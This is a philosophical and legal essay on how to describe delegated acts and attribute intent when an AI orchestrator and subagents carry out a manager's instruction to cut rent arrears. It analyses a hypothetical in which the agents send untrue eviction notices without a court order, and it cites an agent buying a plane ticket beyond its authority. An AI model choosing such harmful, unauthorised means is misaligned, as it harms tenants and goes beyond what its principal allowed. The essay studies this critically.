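*Conventional generation* depends on a rule by which doing one thing, in the right circumstances, counts as doing another. A driver signals a turn by extending his arm out of the car window. Writing on a landlord's behalf that a tenant must leave by a certain date counts as giving notice. An investigator has to know something about housing to identify the rule about notice, because it isn't in the software.

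In *simple generation*, the circumstances alone make one act count as another, without a rule or a further effect. If George has jumped 6 feet, someone who jumps 6 feet 3 inches outjumps him. The four tenants who left were among the 12 in arrears, so driving them out cut the number in arrears to 8, provided nobody else fell behind or caught up. This is true whether or not the four ever pay what they owe. The circumstances also add "telling five tenants something untrue" to the list, since no court had ordered anyone to leave. Calling this a lie would require a view about what the subagent believed. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, notes that mental states can be among the circumstances, so a man dangling a line in the water is fishing if he hopes to catch fish.

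The fourth way, *augmentation generation*, adds a fact to a description already on the list. "Running" becomes "running at 8 miles an hour", "giving notice" becomes "giving notice without a court order", and "driving four tenants from their homes" becomes "driving four disabled tenants from their homes". Löbner sets augmentation apart from the other three ways because the longer description entails the shorter one. Anyone who gives notice without a court order gives notice, whereas a person can flip a switch without turning on a light. To find these descriptions, the investigator has to ask who the tenants were and whether any step that should have come first was skipped, because asking what the act led to won't produce them.

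The four kinds of generation can overlap. Writing to these five people was warning tenants in arrears, partly because they owed rent and partly because of what the words conventionally mean, so it could count as simple or conventional generation. Pfeifer points out that Goldman never meant the kinds to exclude one another. A description can go on the list if at least one kind leads to it.

Goldman's general definition also provides a check on each step. It requires that the agent would not have done the second thing without doing the first, and that in other circumstances he could have done the first without doing the second. If one of the four tenants had already rented a flat elsewhere and was about to move, the notice did not drive him out, and the entry should read "three". Goldman's critics produced pairs of acts that satisfy his definition although neither generates the other in any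 sense he intended. Löbner accepts this and treats the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The check can therefore rule out an entry, but it can't prove that one belongs on the list.

### Drawing the tree

An act can generate several others that do not generate each other. In an example of Goldman's, a man shakes his head to decline a nomination for vice-president. The movement upsets his glasses and indicates refusal. By declining, he disappoints his followers and breaks a long-standing tradition. Goldman diagrammed these relations as *act-trees*. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) argue that act-trees capture how people think about actions better than an alternative approach. They recommend act-trees to lawyers and AI researchers, among others, though they found some of their results surprising.

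This tree for the third subagent reads from the top down, unlike Goldman's, which read from the bottom up. Each line gives the kind of generation that leads to it and whether the description is "on" or "beside" the means-end order.

```
Calling a mail function five times  [on]
└─ causal: writing to five tenants  [on]
   └─ simple: warning tenants in arrears  [on]
      └─ conventional: giving notice  [on]
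         ├─ augmentation: giving notice without a court order  [beside]
         ├─ simple: telling five tenants something untrue  [beside]
         └─ causal: driving four tenants from their homes  [on]
            ├─ augmentation: driving four disabled tenants
            │  from their homes  [beside]
            └─ simple: cutting arrears from 12 to 8  [on]
```

The marks come from asking Anscombe's question "Why?" at each line. The subagent called the mail function to write to the tenants, wrote to warn them, and warned them, by giving notice, so that they would leave. The second subagent's task shows this last step, since it ranked tenants by how likely they were to leave if warned. The number was meant to come down through their leaving. These marks describe the work as the agents carried it out, and the manager may have had fewer or different steps in mind.

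"Giving notice without a court order" lies beside the order because no later step depended on the absence of a court order. It would lie on the order if the subagent had avoided the court because no hearing could take place before 31 March, but nothing in the case suggests this. The description that mentions the tenants' disability also lies beside the order, since no agent knew of the disability and so none could have acted on it. Each of these descriptions would lie on the order if a single fact were different.

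The tree also changes with time, so a list of descriptions needs a date. Ma (2021), in *Agency in Compound Action*, discusses Anscombe's example of someone going to London in order to make her uncle change his will. It would be odd to say she is already making him change it, because nobody can take her success for granted. Likewise, on the day the letters go out, the subagent is writing in order to cut the arrears but is not yet cutting them. An investigator who drew the tree that day could enter the notice and the missing court order as things done, but the departures and the lower arrears only as aims.

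The other two subagents' acts need separate trees. In Goldman's theory, one act generates another only if both have the same agent and neither comes after the other, so extracting the records and ranking the tenants cannot go on the tree for the letters. Pfeifer draws a separate tree for a gunman who happens to whistle "Dixie" while he shoots, but the whistling is unrelated to the shooting. The ranking is closer to a stage in what the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby calls a *compound action*. Ma's example is making an omelette, in which a single intention unites breaking an egg, mixing the batter and the steps that follow. Here three agents share the steps, and the manager's instruction is the natural candidate for what unites them.

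The ranking has its own harm description. Augmentation turns "ranking 12 tenants by how likely each is to leave" into "putting at least four disabled people among the five to be warned". The second description was true of the ranking before the third subagent sent anything, and an investigator who examined only the letters would miss it.

The five letters add a further complication. Goldman describes a man who drives a nail into a wall with four swings of a hammer. Each swing drives the nail in part of the way, and together they make up the larger act of driving it all the way in. Similarly, each call to the mail function sent a letter to one tenant, and together the calls sent letters to five. The investigator should list the single letters as well as the whole, because one tenant stayed, and the tree for that tenant's letter ends before anyone leaves home.

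Pfeifer objects that Goldman cannot always tell such acts apart. Goldman counts acts as the same if they share an agent, a time and a property such as pointing, so a man who points with both hands at once would be pointing only once. A subagent that sent five letters at the same moment would have called the mail function only once. Recording the recipient of each call solves the problem for the list. Pfeifer thinks such added detail doesn't answer the objection to Goldman's theory, because "pointing with the left hand" is a further act that pointing generates by augmentation.

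### When to stop

Miller starts from the claim that any action has infinitely many true descriptions. For example, the third subagent also used electricity and wrote to an odd number of people. The philosopher Hugh McCann thought this endlessness counted against Goldman's theory. Löbner replies that people use Goldman's trees to organise what they know and never try to complete one. This is a fair answer about how people think, but an investigator still has to decide when to stop listing descriptions.

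A workable rule is to extend the list until it covers every description that bears on the dispute. A description bears on the dispute if its truth could change the answer to a question the parties disagree about. The tenants say they never had to leave, so the missing court order belongs on the list. They also complain about who lost their homes, so the disability benefit belongs there too. The manager says she asked only for lower arrears, so the list must include lower arrears and every step by which the agents produced them. The list can omit the fact that the subagent wrote to an odd number of people, because it makes no difference to any of these questions.

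This rule makes the list depend on who frames the dispute. If the manager's staff ask only whether the software worked properly, they can stop once they establish that five letters arrived. The tenants therefore need a chance to add descriptions before the list closes. The list should also reopen when new facts emerge, because it will look complete without the disability benefit until someone learns about it.

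Miller wanted to find the *correct* description of an act among the true ones. He concluded that no set of conditions guarantees correctness. On his account, a true description is correct unless it is defeated by being misleading, that is, by suggesting something false. A list can include many descriptions, so there is no need to choose one, but a selection of true entries can also mislead.

### A list taken from the logs

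Suppose an investigator works only from the system's logs. He writes that the first subagent read a table of payments, the second calculated 12 scores, and the third called a mail function five times. All five calls succeeded, and the number of tenants in arrears fell from 12 to 8. He notes that the agents used only programs they had permission to use, and closes the file. Every entry is true, but by Miller's standard his account is misleading, because anyone who read it would assume that nothing else important had happened.

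More detail from the logs would not supply the missing descriptions. The time of each call and the length of each letter only add detail to "calling a mail function". To describe the act as "giving notice", the investigator has to read the letters and know the rule that makes them notices. "Without a court order" depends on something that did not happen, so records of the agents' actions will show it only if somebody thought to check for an order. The investigator can learn about the disability benefit only from outside the system.

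The technical entries are useful for showing, for example, that the fifth tenant's letter arrived, so he stayed despite the notice and not because it got lost. But they lead the investigator to ask the manager the wrong question. If he asks whether she meant to call a mail function five times, she can truthfully answer that she wasn't aware of doing so, and he still won't know whether she meant the tenants to leave.

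## Testing which descriptions the principal intends

With a full list of descriptions, the investigator can ask the manager of the 40 flats whether she meant her tenants to leave. She will probably say no, and explain that she told the orchestrator to cut the number of tenants in arrears from 12 to 8 by 31 March and that the agents decided for themselves to tell five people to go. That may be true, though she has every reason to say it. Three quick arguments that seem to prove her wrong are all invalid.

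### Three inferences that fail

Let I(F) mean that the principal intends the act under the description F, and let ∴ mean "therefore". The arguments run:

```
Substitution   I(F);  the F-act is the G-act               ∴  I(G)
Foresight      I(F);  she knows that F will bring about G  ∴  I(G)
Means          I(some means to E);  the agent picked M     ∴  I(M)
```

Suppose the manager did intend to give her tenants notice. No court had made an order, so giving notice and giving notice without a court order were the same act. The substitution inference still fails here, as it does with Smith's plank. The manager may have believed that a court had made an order, or not known that the law required one, and in either case she did not intend to give notice without an order.

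Even if the principal wanted a result that the act brought about, it does not follow that the principal intended it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) discuss a well-known example about a man they call Louis, who plans to kill his uncle. While driving to the uncle's house, Louis is so nervous that he crashes and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not intend to run over the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by doing so. Similarly, a manager who is glad that four tenants are gone did not necessarily intend to remove them.

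The foresight inference fails in another of Ward and colleagues' examples. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because destroying it contributes nothing to his plan, but he may well be held responsible for it.

"I am going to fail this exam" can express either foresight or intention. Speaks distinguishes the two by how the speaker justifies the statement. A student who says "I've failed every other one in this class" is giving evidence for a prediction, while one who says that he wants to annoy his parents is giving a reason for an intention. Suppose the manager had told a colleague in February that some of the tenants would leave, and the colleague had asked why. The answer "People that far behind usually do" would show that she foresaw it, while "That's how we get to eight" would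 show that she intended it.

The means inference depends on the word "some". The manager intended the agents to use some means of cutting arrears, but she may not have intended them to use any particular means. Anscombe notes a related puzzle about wanting, that a man can want a wife before there is anyone he wants to marry. Similarly, Ludwig's investor leaves the choice of stocks to his proxy, so there may be no particular stocks he intends the proxy to choose.

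An example in §32 of *Intention* helps show why system logs encourage this mistake. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his shopping list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in what the detective wrote. A principal's instruction is like the shopping list, and the log is like the detective's. If the shopping list has "cheese" on it and the man buys Cheddar, he has followed his list, and the detective is right to write "Cheddar". But nobody could tell from the detective's notes whether the shopping list had "Cheddar" or just "cheese" on it.

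An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, so the manager may still have intended the departures. Showing that she did requires separate evidence.

### Four tests

On the *demand test*, the principal intends a description if she demanded it in her instruction. The manager demanded a cut from 12 to 8, with a deadline, and did not mention notices. The test's advantage is that she cannot revise her instruction afterwards. But people seldom state why they want something done, and they rely on others to understand more than they write. In a lettings office, "cut the arrears" would ordinarily mean "collect the rent", which an investigator who knew nothing about lettings would miss.

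The *"Why?" test* uses Anscombe's question directly, so the principal intends a description if she would give it as her reason. Suppose the owner of the flats will review the figures on 1 April. Asked why she set the agents to work, the manager says she wanted to get the arrears down to eight. Asked why she wanted that, she says she had to get through the review. Getting through the review passes the test, although her instruction did not mention it.

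The investigator can also ask about the agents' steps. If he asks why she was having tenants told to leave, she can reject the question by saying that she was not aware of it. If she answers "to get to eight", she accepts that she was doing it intentionally. This test is weak because by the time anybody asks, she knows the consequences of each answer and can choose the one that suits her.

A better test comes from §22 of *Intention*, where Anscombe discusses what it takes to do P in order that Q. Someone who has this intention cannot calmly accept the objection "But if P, Q won't happen." He has to dispute it or give up the claim that he is doing P for the sake of Q. On the *plan test*, the principal intends a description if her own plan needs it. If someone tells the manager that instructing the orchestrator won't bring the number down, she must disagree or admit that the instruction was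 pointless. But she may be able to calmly accept that it won't make anybody leave. If she can't, because she has no other idea how the number would fall, the departures were part of her plan.

Anscombe gives only a necessary condition for intention, so the objection is better at ruling out intentions than at proving them. A manager who disliked the four tenants might be sorry to hear that they would stay, even if she had given the instruction only for the sake of the figures. The investigator therefore has to find out what purpose the departures were meant to serve, as well as whether she would have been sorry if they had not happened.

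Finally, under the *failure test*, the principal intends a description if she would count the task as failed without it. She would count nine tenants in arrears on 31 March as a failure. Eight would be a success even if the other four had paid instead of leaving, so the departures do not pass the test.

This test is easy to apply, but it identifies only the ends a principal intends and misses the means. The man at the pump would not think his scheme had failed if the household had died of something in the soup, yet he intends to poison their water. Similarly, a manager who had privately counted on the tenants leaving would have been just as pleased if they had paid. The test is more useful for checking whether an instruction expressed what the principal wanted. If the four tenants left without paying what they owed, and the manager regards that as a failure even though the number fell to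 eight, then she wanted the money and her instruction expressed that poorly.

| Description | Did she demand it? | Would she answer "Why?" with it? | Did her plan need it? | Would its absence be a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting arrears from 12 to 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Getting through the owner's review | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making tenants leave, if she never considered how the number would fall | No | No | No | No |
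| Making tenants leave, if she was counting on it | No | Yes, if candid | Yes | No |

The last two rows involve the same instruction and five letters. The demand test and the failure test do not distinguish the two managers, and the "Why?" test does so only if the manager answers honestly. Where the tests disagree, the plan test should take priority, because to intend something as a means is to give it a place in one's plan. The other tests provide evidence of what the plan was.

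That evidence can come from what the manager did. Speaks quotes Anscombe's complaint that people who want to know a man's intentions look only into his mind, when they should begin with what he does. Besides typing one sentence, the manager decided which records the orchestrator could open, and she knew how the arrears had come down in earlier years. If she had uploaded a file showing which tenants had relatives they could move in with, it would be hard to believe that she never thought about anyone leaving.

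### A formal definition

Ward and colleagues express something close to the plan test in mathematics. They start from the idea that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were going to grow anyway.

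This definition is incomplete for two reasons. First, a person may have several reasons that move them to act only in combination. Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but she wouldn't give for any one of these alone. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that the charity starts sending her. Second, an agent may intend different outcomes in different circumstances. A spy who wants enemy submarines to sail into a minefield intends them to go east if the mines are in the east and west if the mines are in the west.

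The definition uses a *structural causal influence model*. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with a function for each variable except the agent's decision, showing how it depends on its causes. Some variables are *utilities*, numbers that measure how good things are for the agent. Chance enters through background variables, and a *setting* is one complete assignment of values to these. A *policy* is a rule by which the agent chooses its decision from what it observes. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. With slightly simplified lettering, the definition is this:

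*Suppose an agent follows policy π. Let U be the set of utility variables, let O be a set of variables in the model, and let REF(π) be a set of other policies that were open to the agent. In setting e, the agent intentionally causes the outcomes of O if:*

1. *there is a set of variables Y that includes all of O, and for each variable v in Y a set of settings w(v), such that e belongs to w(v) for every v in O;*
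2. *there is a policy π′ in REF(π) for which the inequality below holds, where W is the collection of all the sets w(v);*
3. *the inequality fails if Y or any w(v) is replaced by a proper subset of itself.*

```
E_π [ ΣU ]   ≤   E_π′ [ ΣU_(Y_π|W) ]
```

The left side is the total utility the agent expects from its actual policy, π. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative policy, π′, if the variables in Y still took the values π would have given them in the settings listed in W. If the right side is at least as large as the left, the agent preferred π to π′ because π secured those values. Condition 3 excludes anything that did not contribute to this reason, such as Alice's newsletter.

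To apply this to the manager, suppose that reducing the number of tenants in arrears to eight is worth 10 to her and that running the agents costs her 1. Her only alternative is to do nothing, which she expects to leave 12 tenants in arrears. If she is sure that the agents will succeed, giving the instruction is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to her and doing nothing is worth 0. Now suppose the number is guaranteed to fall to eight whatever she does. Doing nothing is then worth 10, which is more than 9, so she would no longer give the instruction. She therefore intends the number to fall to eight.

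Whether she intends the departures depends on what she believes about the agents. If she expects them to collect the overdue rent, she intends the tenants to pay, because guaranteed payments would also make the agents unnecessary. In that case she does not picture anyone leaving, so she could not intend it. If she has no idea how the agents will carry out the instruction, she has only that and the number in mind.

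Suppose, though, that she thinks the agents are equally likely to get the rent in or to get the tenants out. Even though either outcome would suit her, on the definition she intends the tenants to leave in the settings where they do. If only the payments were guaranteed, in the settings where the agents would have collected them, doing nothing would be worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is less than 9. Guaranteeing only the departures also gives 5, while guaranteeing both gives 10, so both are needed.

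The result changes if she puts the chance of departures at only 5 per cent. Guaranteed payments alone are then worth 9.5, more than the instruction's 9, so under condition 3 the departures no longer count as intended. But if the agents cost her 0.1 instead of 1, the instruction is worth 9.9, more than the payments alone, and the departures count as intended again. It seems odd that what a principal intends should depend on what her agents cost. In practice it would be safer to ask whether she relied on the possibility of departures than to trust the exact threshold.

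The test also applies to the subagent that ranked the tenants. Suppose its handoff included the goal of lowering the number as well as the ranking task. It puts the five tenants most likely to leave at the top instead of listing everyone alphabetically. In its model, the ranking determines who gets a warning, the warnings make people leave, and their leaving lowers the number. If the same four departures were guaranteed whatever the ranking, an alphabetical list would do just as well. So the subagent intends the departures, at least in the sense that its plan depends on them, whether or not software has intentions in a richer sense.

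The manager would have been just as satisfied if the four had paid, but so would the subagent, since payment also lowers the number. Being satisfied with another route therefore doesn't distinguish them. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot fetches coffee by getting beans and operating an espresso machine. It would presumably be satisfied with coffee from a shop, but it still intends to operate the machine, because that is how it plans to get the coffee. The subagent's plan needed people to leave, and the manager's may not have. If hers didn't, the subagent intended the act as an eviction but she did not. If the handoff had asked only for an accurate ranking, the plan that needed the departures would have been the orchestrator's.

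Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent intends an outcome only if arrows in its model lead from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to something it values. The fact that the four tenants receive disability benefit was therefore not part of what any agent intended, because it appeared in no agent's model. Nor were the empty flats, provided that nothing the agents valued depended on them. Some philosophers would object that losing a home is too close to being made to leave it for anyone to intend one without the other.

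### Changing the facts and watching the agent

To apply the definition, an investigator must know the agent's beliefs and values, which is rarely possible. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which the investigator fixes an outcome in advance and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition for an agent that always chooses the best policy, however its surroundings change, and departs from its usual policy only to do strictly better.

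One demonstration of the test used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. A user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. The model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model told him to take the aspirin. Under the test, this change is evidence that the model intended to get him to seek help in the first exchange. In another demonstration, the model was told to make a user say "banana" and was also told that he would say it only after saying "monkey". The model hinted at "monkey" until he said it, then moved on to "banana", so the test detected an intended means as well as an intended end.

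An investigator could do the same with the ranking subagent by running it again with a note that four of the tenants had already arranged to move, and checking whether it still put the tenants most likely to leave at the top. Since he cannot rerun the manager, he would have to ask her what she would have done if she had known that four tenants were about to pay, and her reply is only another answer for the "Why?" test.

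One of the GPT-4 demonstrations shows a problem with using the behavioural test to identify intended descriptions. A user asked for an English translation of a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, and the model translated it. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, the model refused. Applied naively, the test absurdly implies that the model had intended to teach him to make C-4, since it stopped once he already knew how. Ward and colleagues see two possible explanations. The model may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user mentioned it, much as Louis did not know who the pedestrian was. Or it may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the explicit mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to instruct him after all.

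Guaranteeing an outcome in a prompt requires naming it, which can give the agent a description it did not have before. The note about tenants moving out could give the ranking subagent such a description. A more careful experiment would compare that note with one that mentions tenants moving out but does not say that any of these 12 will.

### Whether willing the end is willing the means

The tenants reply that the manager wanted the number to fall, that it fell because people left, and that anyone who intends a result also intends what it takes to achieve it.

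The saying comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who put it more narrowly in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He held that someone who wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs his conduct, the means that are *indispensable* to it and in his power. The principle applies to a person who knows that he needs the means. The manager's end required only that four more tenants come off the list than join it, and she certainly willed that. It did not require anyone to leave, since four tenants could have paid.

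Ward and colleagues discuss a similar requirement, *means-end consistency*, which they take from Hal Ashton's work on definitions of intent for algorithms. In their main text it covers any intermediate outcome that is useful for reaching the final goal, but in the appendix it covers only results that the agent must bring about first. This makes little difference for an agent that chooses its own means, because it intends a useful step once it has chosen it, even if it could have chosen another. The difference matters a great deal when a principal leaves the choice to someone else. Kant's principle lets us attribute the indispensable steps to her, but she did not choose the merely useful ones, so attributing those to her requires another argument.

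However, a principal can make a means indispensable by how she sets the task. Suppose the manager had asked for eight by Friday, knowing that none of the 12 tenants could pay before the end of the month and that nobody else would pay for them. The only way to reach eight would then be to get people out. She could not say she had left the means open, because she knew only one was available. If she had set the same deadline without knowing this, the principle would not apply, though she might still be at fault for not finding out.

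In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman explains how someone can settle on an end before settling on the means. People's plans are typically *partial*. A person can decide on Monday to visit a friend in another city at the weekend and leave open whether to drive or take the train. The plan already puts pressure on him to decide how to travel before it is too late, and it rules out conflicting engagements. On Monday he does not yet intend to take the train, but if he later buys a ticket, he will then intend to take it.

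In delegation, the principal makes a partial plan and the agent fills it in. What the agent chooses does not become part of the principal's plan merely by completing it. It would become part of the manager's plan if the orchestrator told her that it meant to tell five tenants to leave and she, relying on this, waited for the arrears figure to drop. §45 of *Intention* discusses what kind of knowledge a man has of a project he directs without seeing it. If he has laid down each step, as someone directing a building site might, and his workers obey, he can say from his orders alone what they are doing. The manager's orders would let her say only that the agents were cutting arrears.

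Partial plans also help with a harder instruction. Suppose she had written, "Get it down to eight by any means." She would plausibly be intending that the agents use some means, and lifting the usual limits on which ones. Those limits exclude a good deal, since most people who hand over a task take it for granted that the agent will not break the law. But lifting them would not mean that she intended every means in advance, eviction included. Bratman holds that a person's intentions should be consistent with one another, and she could not consistently intend both that a tenant stay and pay and that the same tenant be gone.

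She might still have a conditional intention, such as that the tenants should leave if they cannot pay. This is a real intention, and it resembles the case in which she thinks payment and departure equally likely. But she can have it only about means she has considered. If the orchestrator had reached eight by altering the payment records, a manager who never imagined this would not have intended it, whatever she wrote. Given her phrase, though, she could hardly complain that the agents had gone beyond their instructions.

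### The two pumpers

If intention depends on a person's plan, he might try to escape blame by describing his plan carefully. Anscombe considers this in §25 by changing the story of the man at the pump. Pumping is now his ordinary job, and he has no part in the plot. He happens to know that the water is poisoned, but he carries on. When challenged about the poison, he says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." She accepts that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. He intentionally replenishes the water supply, but he does not intentionally replenish it with poisoned water, although he knows that it is poisoned. This does not excuse him, since he knowingly helps to kill people.

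She then supposes that the poisoner has hired a man who also knows about the poison and says that he cares only about the money. Anscombe does not believe him. He earns the money by doing what he was hired to do, which was to pump poisoned water, even if nobody spelled that out. He could honestly deny intending this only if he were cheating his employer, for instance by putting what he took to be an antidote in the water. Otherwise, pumping poisoned water is his means of getting the money, and he cannot disown it. Telling himself as he pumps that he intends only to pump does not change this. As Speaks explains her argument in §27, an intention cannot be an inner announcement like this, because a person could make the announcement without having the intention, for example as a joke.

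The definition by Ward and colleagues gives the same results. The regular pumper gets his wages whether or not the water is poisoned, so nothing he values depends on the poison. The hired man's pay depends on poisoned water reaching the house.

Lusson's account of vicarious action suggests a different diagnosis. On that account, an act done in response to a demand can have a purpose that belongs to the person who made the demand, so the difference between the two men lies in whose demand each is meeting. The regular pumper is meeting a demand for water, and poisoning is no part of the purpose of that demand. The hired man is meeting the poisoner's demand, so his pumping is for the sake of poisoning the household, whether or not he makes that purpose his own.

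The two accounts describe the case differently if the poisoner hires a man to pump the water and does not tell him about the poison. On Anscombe's view, this man does not intend to pump poisoned water, because he doesn't know that he is doing it. On Lusson's, the purpose of his pumping is still to poison the household, just as the smugglers' car turns to avoid a checkpoint that only the passenger knows about. These conclusions are compatible, since one concerns what the man intends and the other what his pumping is for. Anscombe's account is the right one for deciding what the pumper intended, while Lusson's is more useful for tracing a purpose through several agents, some of whom know very little.

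The subagent that sent the letters is like the hired man in one respect, because its job was to tell tenants to leave. The lack of a court order was not part of that job, and the subagent may not have known about it, whereas both pumpers knew about the poison. The manager would be in the hired man's position if a developer had promised her a fee for every flat that became empty. She could then say that she cared only about the fee, but she would still intend the tenants to leave, because she could earn the fee only if they left.

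Without such an arrangement, Lusson's account gives roughly the same result for her as the plan test. On this account, purposes pass down a chain of demands. Lowering the arrears was the manager's purpose, so it was also the purpose of the letters, even if the subagent that sent them had never heard of the figure of eight. The orchestrator added the purpose of getting tenants out, which passed to the subagents below it. But the account doesn't provide a way for that purpose to pass back up to the manager, who had demanded a lower number and may have expected four cheques.

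## Descriptions the principal authorised, foresaw or avoided learning

If the manager of the 40 flats expected cheques, she did not intend her agents to drive anyone out. Her tenants may still hold her responsible if she gave the agents permission to do it, knew that it would happen, or arranged not to find out. Agency law, English criminal law and an American patent case provide tests for these three situations. The tests show which facts about the manager are relevant, though they were not made for tenancy disputes.

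### What the instruction permitted

An agent who does what the principal has allowed acts with *actual authority*. The standard American statement is §2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. Open Casebook's law-school text *Agency Law* (2025) reproduces the section. Authority covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Both depend on what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. For example, a driver taking a package across the country for someone can buy petrol on that person's behalf.

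The word "reasonably" limits the assistant's authority. In one of Open Casebook's examples, a bike shop owner gives an assistant five dollars and asks for a cup of coffee. The assistant buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the owner's account, so that there will always be good coffee. He probably had no authority to do so. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a closer case. At three in the afternoon, an employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without mentioning cost. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although two others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority, because the job was urgent and the employer had set no price limit.

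Desai and Riedl also cite an example from researchers at OpenAI, in which a user asks an AI agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys a ticket to Japan. The flight would help somebody get the ingredients, so an act can serve the principal's objective without being authorised. A reasonable assistant would have tried a local shop, or asked. The user authorised the agent to buy cream cheese, even a brand he had never heard of, but not a plane ticket.

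On Davidson's criterion, an act is a person's if it is intentional under at least one description. By contrast, a single description can put an act outside an agent's authority, if a reasonable agent would have seen that the principal had not allowed an act of that kind. The purchase can be described as "obtaining ingredients", which fits the user's request, but it is unauthorised because it is also "buying a ticket to Japan".

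The Nebraska Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009). Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his mother for about ten years, on her instructions. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers, including an agreement to arbitrate any dispute, without discussing them with her. The court held that he had authority to sign what the home required for admission, but not the arbitration agreement, because she could have entered the home without it. Likewise, the manager's agents needed to contact tenants about their debts to reduce the arrears, but they did not need to tell anyone to leave.

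These rules do not apply directly to an orchestrator, since the law recognises only people and bodies with legal capacity as agents. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which seems the right use for it here. An investigator can ask what a reasonable person in the orchestrator's position would have understood, and need not decide whether software understands anything.

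How an agent should read an instruction can also change after the principal gives it. DeMott (2015), who drafted the Restatement as its reporter, says in *Defining agency and its scope* that an agent must interpret an instruction by what it reasonably understands the principal would want *at the time it acts*. She describes the agent as an extension of the principal, unlike a trustee, who takes the principal's place and decides what would be best. Suppose the manager gave her instruction on 1 March and on 10 March uploaded agreements letting three tenants pay in instalments. Her instruction still contains the word "eight", but an agent choosing whom to press on 15 March should infer that she wants those three left alone. An investigator who reads only the original instruction would miss this change.

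Sometimes the agent should ask the principal for clarification. Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law can oblige an agent to do so, and that computer scientists have proposed building AI agents that are uncertain about their principal's goals and so more likely to ask. A principal who must answer every question might as well do the job herself, but a question about telling five people to leave their homes would still have been worth the interruption.

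### Authority without intention, and intention without authority

The employer with the urgent document authorised the $150 courier without intending the assistant to use that courier or spend that sum. DeMott explains that this is possible because a principal consents in advance rather than to each transaction separately. Her consent continues and can bind her to a transaction that she would by then prefer to avoid. If the employer later decides privately that he will pay at most $80, he no longer wants a $150 delivery, but the assistant still has authority to buy one until there is some sign of the change.

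DeMott points out that the law is stricter about disloyal acts, such as an agent's taking a secret profit. The principal must consent to the specific act, or to a type of act she could reasonably expect, and the agent must tell her the facts that would affect her decision. A general instruction to get good results wouldn't be enough.

Conversely, a principal can intend something she has not authorised, because actual authority depends on what she has conveyed to the agent. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who reads in a trade magazine that bike-shop owners like their assistants to fetch coffee, and buys coffee on the owner's account. Even if the owner wanted coffee, the assistant probably acts without actual authority, because he got the idea from the magazine and not from the owner.

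A manager who privately counts on her tenants leaving is in the same position as the owner, though her wish is less innocent. She intends the departures, but she has said nothing that would lead a reasonable agent to tell people to go. She may be right that she never authorised that, but this does not answer the charge that she intended it.

A principal can still be responsible for what an agent does without actual authority. Open Casebook lists other grounds on which an agent's contract can bind her. One is *apparent authority*, when an outsider reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the agent speaks for her. Another is *ratification*, when she adopts the agent's act afterwards. If the manager discovers the notices on 2 April and relies on them to relet the flats, she adopts them, which she had not done in March, but she still did not intend them when the agents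 sent them.

### Permission to appoint subagents

The manager gave her instruction to one orchestrator, and three subagents did the work. Traditionally, an agent may not hand its job to somebody else, but Kolt gives two exceptions from the Restatement. An agent can appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes, based on something the principal has said or done, that she consents. It can also appoint one in an emergency, or in other unforeseen circumstances, when it cannot reach the principal and must act to protect her interests.

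The orchestrator needed the manager's consent to appoint a subagent, since a deadline of 31 March is not an emergency and she was presumably easy to reach. If she bought a product that its maker advertised as a team of agents, she agreed to subagents in general, much as a client who hires a large law firm expects junior staff to do some of the work. If she thought she was using a single program, her consent is doubtful. Either way, permission to appoint a subagent does not cover everything the subagent does, and the orchestrator could hardly pass on authority to evict people if it had none itself.

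Agency law also makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. A client whose lawyer hires a careless investigator can complain to the lawyer. An orchestrator cannot pay compensation, so the manager would have to turn to the company that supplied it. Kolt also asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well, a question the old rules do not settle. If the subagent reports only to the orchestrator, what the manager can foresee depends on what the orchestrator passes on.

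### Approving rules instead of single acts

Nobody could approve every call to a mail function. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, observe that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules for what others may do, and they propose the same for AI agents. (They use "ratify" for approval in advance, but in law it usually means approval afterwards.) A rule marks out a *delegation envelope*, the set of actions an agent may take by itself. The agent must ask at the boundary, and outside the envelope it must refer the matter to someone with authority or do nothing.

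With simpler letters than theirs, the envelope D is:

```
D = { a : m(a) and e(a) and p(a) and i(a) }
```

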